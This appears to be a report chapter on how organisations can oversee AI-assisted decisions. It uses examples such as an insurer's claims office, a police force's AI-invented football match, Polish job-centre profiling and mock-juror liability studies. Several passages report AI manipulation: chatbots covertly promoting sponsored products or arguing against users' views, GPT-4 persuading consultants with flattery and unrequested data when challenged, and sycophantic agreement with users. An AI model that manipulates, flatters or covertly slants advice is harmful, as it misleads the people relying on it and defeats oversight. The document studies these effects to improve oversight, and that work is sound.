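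The same thing happens if the second AI reads the first one's summary instead of the original file, even if different companies built the two systems. An AI checker should therefore work from the original material. Wang and colleagues judged that a separate AI judge reading the unused evidence could have caught many of the failures they studied, but they did not build one to test this. An office can run both systems on cases with known answers and count the mistakes they share.

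Human sources can lack independence too. A colleague who has read the AI's recommendation can no longer give an independent second opinion, and three news articles that copied one press release count as one source. For the burst pipe claim, the office could ring the plumber, send an adjuster or check the address against the policy register. It can't do this for every claim, so it makes sense to reserve the costly checks for large payouts and for facts that the whole decision depends on.

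### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can serve as a second source, but only if they form a view before they see the AI's answer. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience.

The remedy is to change the order of work. The handler opens the file without the AI's output, enters a payout and a one-line reason, and can't edit that entry afterwards. The software then shows the AI's figure. If the two differ, the handler goes back to the evidence and records which figure they chose and why. This also gives the office a record of handlers' first answers, which few offices keep, as the first section noted.

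*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this order and two other designs that interrupted quick acceptance, one in which people had to ask for the AI's advice and one in which they had to wait for it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. An organisation that chooses a design by asking staff which they prefer may therefore pick the one that reduces overreliance least.

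Newer evidence on judging first is less favourable. In the randomised trial of diagnosis in the previous section, clinicians who judged first were slightly less accurate on average than those who saw the AI's opinion first. The AI was more accurate than the unaided clinicians, so relying on it usually helped. We can learn little from that average about cases where the AI is wrong, which is when an independent first judgement should matter most. Judging first is therefore most justified where the AI makes more mistakes than this one did, or where a missed mistake does serious harm.

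Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer can also fail. Reviewers in a hurry may enter a token first answer because they know the AI's is coming. Others may defend their first answer against a better one from the AI, which replaces overreliance with under-reliance. Reviewers also can't reasonably write a complete program or read a thousand pages just to have something to compare with the AI's version. For such tasks, they can instead write down in advance what a correct output must contain, such as a zero balance after an equal charge and refund.

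Johnson suggests a version that takes less work, in which staff do a random one case in ten with no AI output. This gives the office an ongoing baseline of unaided judgement to compare with the assisted work. Johnson does not report a trial of the idea, and one in ten is only an example. The method protects the other nine cases only indirectly, by showing managers where assisted and unaided decisions differ.

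### Finding out how decisions turned out

Most reviewers never learn which of their decisions were wrong. The coding experiment gives some reason to think that telling them would help. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. Their checks were more often aimed at the right risk and they recognised more of the defects, though they were no more likely to do extra checks.

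The feedback may not explain all of the improvement, because everyone received it and had also had more practice. One participant said that an unexpected failure made them suspect "there might be a trap in the questions", a suspicion that might not last in an ordinary job. Participants' confidence hardly changed. The effect of a single warning may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is only weak evidence that feedback should be regular.

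To give reviewers feedback, an office has to store each decision with the AI's output and the reviewer's reason, choose a date when the outcome should be known, and send the result to the reviewer. The claims office could compare each settlement with the final repair bill after six months. A single result can mislead, since a sensible estimate may turn out wrong when a builder finds rot behind a wall, so reviewers learn more from seeing twenty similar cases together.

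Complaints are a poor substitute because they come mostly from claimants who receive too little, and rarely from those who receive too much. An office that learned only from complaints would gradually become more generous while its staff believed it was becoming more accurate.

A harder problem is that some decisions prevent anyone from seeing whether they were right. Suppose a lender's AI recommends accepting 800 of 1,000 loan applications and refusing 200, and its reviewers agree every time. Of the 800 borrowers, 760 repay, so 95% of the acceptances were right, but the lender does not know how many of the 200 refused applicants would have repaid. The AI was right in 760 of the 1,000 cases (76%) if all of them would have, and in 960 (96%) if none would have. Another year of repayment records for accepted borrowers would not narrow that range. A new AI trained on those records would also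 lack data on whether refused applicants would have repaid.

The most direct remedy is to accept a small random sample of the cases the AI would refuse. If the lender approves 20 of the 200 and 12 repay, the best estimate is that 60% of the refusals are mistaken, although with so few cases the true share could easily be 40% or nearly 80%. The lender has to be able to afford the losses, and a loan that someone can't repay may harm the borrower too. Where a random sample would be too harmful, as with releasing dangerous prisoners to test a risk score, the organisation can have someone who hasn't seen the AI's output reassess a sample of refusals from the original file, or find out what happened to similar people elsewhere. Successful appeals also help, but they come from people with the time and confidence to appeal.

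### The football match that never took place

In October 2025 West Midlands Police assessed the risk from visiting fans at Aston Villa's home match against Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November, and advised a safety advisory group, a local forum that the city council had convened to consider crowd safety. The force wrote in its report to the group's meeting on 24 October that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. Cooke (2026) told the Home Secretary in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that there was no such match.

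Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, had received contradictory accounts of where the claim came from. The chief constable said that the force had used no AI. Another interviewee said that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, records that the chief constable wrote to confirm that the claim came from Copilot, after telling the MPs first that it came from "social media scraping" and later that it came from a Google search. The MPs had seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had initially told the chief constable about it.

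The group originally decided to ban the visiting fans on 16 October, eight days before it received the report, so the invented match did not cause that decision. AI may still have influenced it. According to the Home Affairs Committee, a letter from a senior officer on 10 October already contained questionable information about disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in 2024, some of it from an AI search. Cooke found that the oral briefing on 16 October did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, but that the commanders would have had them in mind. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) says the 24 October report underpinned the ban, which fits the dates only if the IOPC means the group's review of the decision that day. In August 2026 the IOPC was still investigating an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of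 the briefings.

The West Ham claim came without a source. If the report had needed a link or a named record for each past match, its writer would have had to look for one and would have found none. A note of the original search would also have kept the chief constable from giving MPs two wrong explanations. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure whose staff could have asked for the source, but some of the material bypassed it, and the officer responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Cooke concluded that, as a result, the force did not validate all the material it relied on.

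The errors about Amsterdam are different because the force had an independent source and misused it. Officers had spoken to the Dutch police and held official Dutch reports. The force still reported that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, whereas according to the Dutch, one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal, apparently by a pro-Palestinian group. It also reported that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, although its own records showed about 2,000 and the Dutch police told inspectors 1,200. Cooke attributed the slant to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits existing beliefs. AI does not explain all of these errors, since the chief constable later called the figure of 5,000 a "professional assumption".

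Nobody on the advisory group compared the report with what happened in Amsterdam either, although the events were on public record. *The Sunday Times* did so by asking the Dutch police about details in the report, and it published its doubts in November.

The force could not get direct outcome feedback, because the fans stayed away and nobody could see how they would have behaved. The nearest substitute was the experience of police elsewhere, but the force apparently spoke only to Dutch police, although Maccabi had played European matches in other places more recently.

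Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) describes several recommendations about AI that came from the inspectorate's final report in September 2026. They say that chief constables should put robust quality checks around AI-assisted intelligence, and that members of advisory groups should declare when they have used AI and always have a person verify the material it generates. A declaration would have given readers of the West Midlands report reason to be suspicious. Verification by a person is a weaker protection than it sounds, since the most senior level of the force had approved that report before it went out. The rule needs to name what the person must check the material against, such as a fixture list for a claim about a past football match.

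## Showing how AI and the reporting chain change what decision-makers see

Requiring a source for every factual claim would have caught the invented football match, but it can't reveal a fact that never reaches the decision-maker. An executive can check every sentence of a one-page briefing, find them all true, and still approve a bad plan because an important condition was left out two documents earlier. Less obviously, software removes options before anyone sees them, a fluent answer hides how little evidence supports it, and a chatbot repeats the opinion of the person typing. Some of these distortions come from AI and others from the people who pass its work along.

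### Options that software filtered or ranked

Suppose 300 people apply for a job and a recruiter picks one from an AI-generated shortlist of 20. The recruiter makes the final choice, but the software has already removed 280 applicants. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the company co-founder Tony Bader argues that people now commonly approve an outcome after an AI has ranked the options, filtered the evidence and set a default. Bader offers no data on how much this changes decisions.

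An experiment on shopping suggests that ranking alone may matter less than how the AI describes each option. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue, after secretly marking a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a search engine put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% did. The experiment didn't test what happens when software removes options entirely, such as job applicants whom a recruiter then never sees.

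An AI may also leave out an option because training has made the AI unlikely to recommend that option. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) gave language models 20 choices between two courses of action and tested whether a change of circumstances, such as a crisis or pressure from competitors, would reverse their recommendation. It compared Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training, which trains a model towards values such as safety and honesty. After this training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation, and leading commercial models were at least as rigid. Some of this rigidity is useful, because the same training prevents harmful advice.

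Park also calculates how far a model has to move from its usual behaviour to reverse a recommendation. If it recommends an option with probability *p* under neutral wording, the distance to an even split is

½ ln(1 / [4p(1 − p)]),

using a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The distance is 0.51 when p is 0.90, 1.61 when p is 0.99 and 2.76 when p is 0.999. An alternative that the model picks once in a thousand runs is therefore more than five times as far out of reach as one it picks once in ten, and better prompts may not be enough to reach it.

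Language models can also narrow the options by recommending what is fashionable. Fortune (2026) describes a study led by Esade Business School in which models advising on a workplace problem favoured the answer closest to current buzzwords over the one that best fitted the case.

The shortlist can show the number of applicants rejected for each reason, such as "190 lacked the licence, 90 scored below 60", so that the recruiter can see how it was filtered. The recruiter should be able to open any rejected application, and should read a few at random. To test AI advice on a single decision, someone can ask the question ten times as it stands and ten times with one important fact changed. If the recommendation stays the same every time, it probably doesn't depend on that fact.

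### Caveats that disappear before approval

Hill's imagined chain of analyst, AI summary, briefing and approval illustrates what Hill calls *qualification attrition*. As information passes from one form to another, it loses something that the decision depends on, such as an assumption, a degree of uncertainty, the origin of a figure or a colleague's objection. A two-line summary can avoid this by keeping the one condition that matters, which can be hard to find in a forty-page report.

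Hill calls the result a *formation–authorisation gap*. People form a judgement in one place and someone else authorises it in another. The gap is the difference between the grounds a sound decision needs and the grounds the person approving it can find, understand and question.

Suppose an analyst at the insurer writes this memo:

> Moving all burst-pipe repairs to Contractor B would save about £400,000 a year (2,000 repairs at £200 less each), if B keeps its introductory price after the first year. The £200 figure comes from a six-month trial in one city during a mild winter. I am moderately confident in this estimate. The northern claims manager objects because B has no crews there.

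An AI condenses it to "A six-month trial suggests that Contractor B would save about £400,000 a year if it keeps its introductory price. One regional manager objects." A manager then writes in a briefing, "A trial shows that Contractor B would save £400,000 a year at its current price. We will manage some regional concerns during the rollout." The executive signs a form that reads "Approve Contractor B for all burst-pipe repairs. Annual saving: £400,000."

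| Analyst's qualification | AI summary | Manager's briefing | Approval form |
|---|---|---|---|
| The saving depends on B keeping its introductory price | Kept | Weakened to "at its current price" | Gone |
| The trial covered one city in a mild winter | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Confidence is moderate | Weakened to "suggests" | Gone | Gone |
| The northern manager objects because B has no crews there | Reason gone | Weakened to "some regional concerns" | Gone |

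If B raises its price by £250 a repair in the second year, the saving of £400,000 becomes a loss of £100,000 a year. The executive could have asked for a price guarantee but had no reason to think of it. A more careful AI would have solved only part of the problem, because the manager changed "suggests" to "shows" and presented a serious objection as a detail of the rollout.

Hill's untested theory predicts that a wide gap leads to poorly founded decisions even when the original analysis is good and everyone relies on the AI sensibly. Hill accepts that if this prediction is false, the theory only restates existing ideas about poor decision-making. Staff dropped caveats long before AI, so a fair test would have to compare AI summaries with human ones. AI could make the problem worse by producing more intermediate versions, faster and with a more finished look.

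An organisation can still use the two measurements that Hill proposes. It can compare successive versions of a recommendation and mark each qualification as kept, weakened or gone, as in the table. It can also ask the person who approved the recommendation to name the main conditions behind the decision, then compare the answer with the analyst's memo. If an executive can name none of the four conditions, the gap between the answer and the memo is wide, even if Contractor B turns out well.

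### Uncertainty behind a fluent answer

The analyst's doubt was in the memo at first, and people edited it out. A language model often gives a plausible answer with no sign of doubt, and this seems to affect whether people admit their own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their AI almost always got wrong, so that following its advice couldn't count as sensible delegation.

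Study 3 randomly assigned 843 participants to answer questions with or without the option of asking the AI for its answer, and with or without money at stake. Those playing for money gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Each question included a reminder of these payoffs.

| | Said "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
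| No AI, no money | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

(The last column is the remainder after the other two.)

When no money was at stake, access to the AI cut "I don't know" answers by 30 percentage points and correct answers by 17. Some people must therefore have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, rather than only using the AI's guesses to fill gaps in their knowledge. People with access to the AI were also much more confident. In Study 2, which asked about confidence, their average rating when no money was at stake was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people on their own.

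Financial incentives helped somewhat. In Study 3, people with incentives consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer more often and got more answers right. They still declined far less often than people without AI. Making people ask for the AI's advice does not seem to help. Without incentives, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1% when the AI's answer appeared automatically in Study 4, much as they did when people had to request it.

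The study's most important limit is that its AI was nearly always wrong. If an office's AI is right 95% of the time, most of the answers people give instead of "I don't know" will be right too, and Marcoccia and colleagues haven't tested whether such an accurate AI reduces admissions of doubt as much. The study also used film trivia with tiny stakes. Even so, a claims handler who used to write "photos unclear, send an adjuster" may stop once every file arrives with a figure the AI states confidently.

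Xu and colleagues found that an AI's confidence score may not reveal the problem. A summary that lists the facts missing from the file is more useful. The office can also track the share of cases that handlers mark as undecidable. If that share falls from 12% to 1% after the AI is introduced, while claimants' photographs are as blurry as before, the handlers are probably settling cases without enough evidence.

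### Agreement with the person asking

Researchers call an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user *sycophancy*. In the contractor example, a manager who already favours the change might ask a chatbot, "Why is Contractor B our best option?" The chatbot will probably produce some reasons. If these go into the briefing as "AI analysis supports the move", the executive mistakes the manager's own view for a second opinion.

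It is less clear how far this changes decisions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites 2025 work by Rathje and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues in which sycophantic models increased people's confidence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), however, people rated an AI's advice more convincing than a human's (5.0 versus 3.5 on average), but neither kind of advice changed what they did when money was at stake. Their confidence also didn't differ significantly from that of people who got no advice.

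Ordinary chatbots may even moderate opinions. The regressions in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) suggest that people who leaned towards either end of a scale moved towards the middle after talking to a standard chatbot. Talking to an AI therefore doesn't necessarily harden the user's view. The danger for professional decisions is plausible, but these experiments don't establish it.

A manager can check for sycophancy in a few minutes by asking the same question in two new conversations, saying in one that they are leaning towards switching contractors and in the other that they are leaning towards staying. If the recommendation follows the stated preference, it should not go into the briefing. Attaching the original question to any AI analysis also helps, because an executive can then see if it was a leading question.

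### Persuasion when someone challenges the answer

An AI doesn't always change its answer when a user questions it. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees using OpenAI's GPT-4. They had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and looked at what happened when the consultants questioned the AI's suggestions.

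When a consultant questioned its conclusion, GPT-4 first answered with more statistics supporting it. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the conclusion. It answered further questions with a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and friendly reassurance. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm people and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

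The study is good evidence of how GPT-4 responded, but weaker evidence of harm. Walsh doesn't say how often the consultants accepted a wrong answer. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, mentions 244 consultants rather than 72, though the 72 may be the ones who tried to check the AI's work. Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business case may not have had a correct answer. A good business student might also defend a recommendation against a sceptical professor.

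It is hard to tell stubbornness from a sound defence without a correct answer, which a quiz provides. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), an AI was more persuasive than people who were paid to persuade, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. Quiz-takers' accuracy rose or fell accordingly, so an argument's persuasiveness was a poor guide to whether it was true.

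The consultant study advises people to check facts outside the chat, ask the AI for neutral language and use a separate AI to criticise the output, but Walsh reports no tests of this advice. A reviewer who challenges the AI can also choose to count a reply only if it points to a record that they can open and haven't already seen. Saving the exchange with the decision lets a colleague see whether the reviewer changed their mind because of new evidence, such as an invoice, or only after more argument.

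### Hidden slant

GPT-4 had no instructions to mislead the consultants, but a supplier could deliberately build a slant into a tool. The best evidence on covert persuasion suggests this would be rather ineffective. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 American voters to use the researchers' own chatbot. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

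Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question index, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant in the researchers' test. The open conversation's effect was 0.36 standard deviations.

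One reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to make its argument. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and four in ten people in that group never encountered the subject. But this can't explain the whole difference, because even among people who did receive the argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert remarks were also short, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open chat.

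This is reassuring about political opinions and general-purpose chatbots, but less so about tools at work. An AI that drafts every claims decision could influence each one without the subject having to come up first. In that respect, claims handlers are more like the book buyers who came to the chatbot for a recommendation in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. When the researchers told that chatbot to hide its intentions, 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book, about twice the rate expected by chance. Few of these participants noticed the promotion, and they averaged 9.5% on a score for correctly identifying the promoted books.

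People's choice of book is also easy to influence, because many books will do and a poor choice does little harm. Claims handlers, by contrast, have professional knowledge and, ideally, the photographs. Neither experiment tested professionals with evidence to hand, or a slant created by leaving facts out, so the size of the danger at work is uncertain.

Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors can look for it by giving the chatbot the same prompts and comparing its answers. An insurer could keep 100 old claims files and run them through the AI after every update. If the average suggested payout falls from £2,400 to £2,200 and the insurer hasn't changed its policy, someone should ask the supplier why. This test would also expose accidental changes, which may be more common than deliberate ones.

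### How an AI agent reached its result

AI agents add another way for information to get lost, because they choose many of their own steps. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh call the difference between what someone asks an agent to do and what it does the *goal-plan-execution gap*. An agent can misread the goal when making a plan, or depart from a reasonable plan when carrying it out.

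Their fieldwork followed a computational biology laboratory testing coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used data from only one fly. By luck, that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the agent's results fell within the permitted margin and it passed. The researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed the steps. An office agent could make the same mistake by calculating the saving from Contractor B at one large branch and reporting it as the average for twelve branches.

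Recording every step an AI system takes doesn't ensure that reviewers see those steps, because the record can be too long to read. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. Few reviewers would read that much to check a two-word answer. An agent's own explanation can't replace the record, because the explanation may also be wrong.

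Passi and Singh instead recommend showing people the few signs that would reveal a serious failure in time to act. The laboratory's lead researcher on the project used a simple graph of a walking fly's left and right legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, and if they don't, the data are wrong. But this check catches only some errors. If an agent moved data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one, it could shift every label by one video frame, and the graph would still look right. A team therefore needs several checks, based on how its agents have failed before.

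On their account, effective oversight has four components:

- *knowledge* of what the agent can do and how it fails
- *observation* of its actions, including the intermediate steps
- *control* over what it may do and which data it may use
- *intervention* in time to correct a failure.

Passi and Singh argue that the makers of agents focus on intervention, by adding pause buttons and approval prompts, and neglect knowledge and observation. A pause button helps little if users can't tell when to press it. Their four components overlap with the conditions Sterz and colleagues set out, since knowledge and observation provide epistemic access, while control and intervention depend on causal power. The fieldwork shows why each component matters in one laboratory, but it didn't test whether providing all four reduces mistakes.

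### Records that keep the caveats

Most of these checks depend on someone having kept an earlier version. The simplest way to do that is to attach a short record to each important recommendation and have the software copy it unchanged from memo to summary to approval form. For the contractor decision, it might read:

- **Claim and conditions:** saves £400,000 a year, only if B keeps its introductory price. Confidence moderate.
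- **Source:** analyst's memo of 3 March, based on a six-month trial in one city in a mild winter. AI summary and prompt attached.
- **Objection:** northern claims manager. B has no crews in the region.
- **Rejected options:** keep the current contractors, or use B only in the south.

Anyone can add to the record, but a person who removes a line has to give their name and a reason. Hill warns that preserving every detail would make approval impossible, so the record should hold only qualifications that could change the decision. That includes the price condition but not the trial's exact start date. Objections will appear only if staff dare to make them ("Making it safe to report doubts and mistakes" covers this).

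The evidence for such records is thin. Hill proposes preserving qualifications, Bader proposes recording what the AI ranked and filtered, and Passi and Singh propose letting people click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, but none tested their proposal. Researchers have tested some related measures, with mixed results. Salvi and colleagues warned some book buyers that the chatbot would promote certain titles, and labelled those titles "Sponsored". With the warning and label, the average score for identifying the promoted books rose from 17.9% to 35.1%, but the share of people who chose a sponsored book did not fall significantly (55.5%, compared with 61.2% without them).

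Warnings that stay on the screen may do better. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which such warnings tended to improve appropriate reliance, while other measures reduced overreliance but slowed decisions. Xu and colleagues' experiment is probably the nearest test of showing rejected options. People in it saw the AI's two most likely answers and still did poorly when its main answer was wrong.

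An organisation that introduces these records should therefore test them. Hill suggests experiments that keep the analysis the same and vary whether its qualifications reach the person who approves it. The insurer could attach the record to a random half of its recommendations for six months, then check whether approvers can name the conditions behind each decision and how often they added a safeguard, such as a price guarantee. If the record improves neither measure, the insurer should redesign it or stop using it.

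## Giving reviewers real authority to overrule the AI

An executive who learns that the saving from Contractor B depends on an introductory price can act on this only if they are free to refuse the contract. Organisations that keep a human reviewer usually give that person formal permission to disagree with the AI, through a policy or a button on the screen.

But reviewers can have permission to overrule the AI without being able to use it in practice. Suppose the claims handler's software has a "change amount" button, but pressing it opens a form with ten boxes. The queue allows four minutes per file, no guidance explains when a change is justified, and the team leader asks only about changed files. The handler will probably seldom use the button, despite having full permission. Reviewers need an override that works, enough time, clear criteria, incentives that don't punish disagreement,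 and a fair division of blame when something goes wrong.

Some reviewers don't even have formal permission to overrule the AI. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS points out that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. Anyone reading the group's terms could have seen that, but a lack of authority is harder to notice when staff have permission on paper and can't use it, as happened in Poland's job centres.

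### The Polish job centres, 2014–2019

In 2014 Poland's public employment service began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. A counsellor interviewed each person and chose answers from fixed lists. The software combined these answers with data already on file, 24 items in all, and calculated how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to work. The scoring formula was simple, but the counsellors were in the same position as someone reviewing an AI's recommendation.

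According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* (2019), between 2% and 5% of people were put in the first profile, for those likely to find work quickly. About two thirds were put in the second, which got most of the resources. The remaining 30% or so, who had serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, were put in the third. Wrongly putting people in the third profile could do real harm, because it shut them out of the regular support programmes and job centres offered them little else, and they had no right of appeal.

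Counsellors could reject the software's profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) cites 2015 labour ministry figures showing that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how to do it. *Time to Question if We Should* (Delobelle, Scott and colleagues) reports that staff accepted even profiles they knew to be wrong.

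Reviewers of an excellent system should rarely change anything, so a low override rate isn't proof of failure. But it limits how many errors the overrides can have corrected. If one profile in ten was wrong, changing 0.58% of all profiles could have fixed at most 5.8% of the errors. There were also reasons to doubt the profiles. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and 44% of job centres told a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work.

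Counsellors had very little time. In 2014 each looked after an average of 234 unemployed people. That December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less.

Counsellors could override the software, but doing so took effort and drew attention. They had to type a justification to change a profile, whereas accepting the software's result required no explanation. They also saw an on-screen warning that the system recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect these records.

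The criteria for overriding the formula were also poor. The ministry's training material told counsellors they could change a profile if a person's attitude didn't seem to match their answers. This might help catch someone gaming the interview, but it was little use to a counsellor who thought the formula had misjudged an honest person. The EDPS also mentions insufficient training and a lack of clear guidance on when to override.

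Finally, some managers took away in practice what the rules allowed. According to the EDPS, local managers sometimes discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. ("Making it safe to report doubts and mistakes" covers the related fear of speaking up among colleagues.)

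It isn't clear which obstacle mattered most. *How context matters* (2025), a later study of the same algorithm, groups the influences on counsellors into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Every job centre had the same software, but in many areas the computer effectively made the decision, while in others counsellors treated its result as one part of a wider assessment. That suggests local management made a difference.

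The 0.58% figure also understates how much influence counsellors had. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that the interviews gave counsellors plenty of room to work around the algorithm without openly correcting it, and that some did. The 22 listed reasons for difficulty in finding work did not include homelessness, so for a homeless person one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the main problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and poor job-search skills if it seemed to be hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the score.

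Workarounds like these are worse than open overrides because they leave no reason that anyone can check. The third-profile habit may have denied homeless people help that the software would have allowed them. Such workarounds also mislead the people running the system, whose records show almost complete agreement.

The government scrapped profiling in 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have decided which data the system used. The ruling therefore did not settle whether the counsellors' oversight was adequate.

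An organisation can avoid some of these problems by making it as easy to disagree with the AI as to agree with it. It could ask for a one-line reason in both cases, and have managers check a random sample of accepted outputs as well as overrides. It could also state in writing that local managers may not ban overrides. None of the studies of the Polish system tested these changes, but the changes would address obstacles that the counsellors described.

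### What reviewers do when they are free to overrule

Removing the obstacles doesn't ensure that people overrule the right outputs. In an experiment at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, professionals were completely free to ignore an AI that discriminated (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

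The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. To represent job performance, the applicants did as many sums as they could in five minutes. To represent a loan, they received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict how well each applicant would do. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

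Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each made 12 choices between two applicants. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone, with a fair AI or with a generic one. They told those with an AI which kind it was, and warned the generic group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Everyone was paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

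The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they followed neither very closely. When the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice.

The advice still influenced them. Those working alone tended to favour women, those with the generic AI tended to favour men, and those with the fair AI showed no clear preference by gender. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. In all three groups, people's own preferences for certain kinds of applicant affected their choices to about the same extent. Freedom to overrule the AI therefore didn't stop the generic AI's bias from reaching the final decisions, and it also let people overrule the fair AI for their own reasons.

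In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer's point of view. They didn't express willingness to challenge its guidelines, and they put its interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because it comes from 13 volunteers and the researchers didn't randomly vary the employer's interests. The finding is still plausible, and it means an organisation can't assume its reviewers will protect applicants or customers at its expense unless it tells them to.

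The participants also asked for better guidance on when to override. A recruitment team could list acceptable grounds, such as "the AI lacked a relevant fact", "the AI got a fact wrong" and "the AI used something our policy excludes". Reviewers would record which one applied. The list also needs an "other" option with space for an explanation, since nobody can foresee every case. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the resulting decisions for bias. For example, if recruiters mostly use "other" to move men up the shortlist, their overrides may be adding bias that better software won't fix.

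### Blame for disagreeing with the AI

A reviewer with good grounds for overruling the AI may still hold back if they expect to be blamed for a mistake. Two experiments with mock jurors suggest that radiologists have reason to worry about this.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) covers the first. More than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists who faced lawsuits for missing an abnormality, in one case bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Participants read randomly assigned information about the AI, including whether it had found the bleeding and, for some, how often it made mistakes.

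The second experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), used a similar case with 282 people. This time the AI always found the bleeding and the radiologist always missed it. Half the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had looked at it before seeing the result and again afterwards.

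| Experiment | What participants read about the missed bleeding | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No AI | Just over 56% |
| 2025 | AI also missed it | 50% |
| 2025 | AI also missed it, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |
| 2025 | AI found it | Nearly 75% |
| 2026 | AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once | Nearly 75% |
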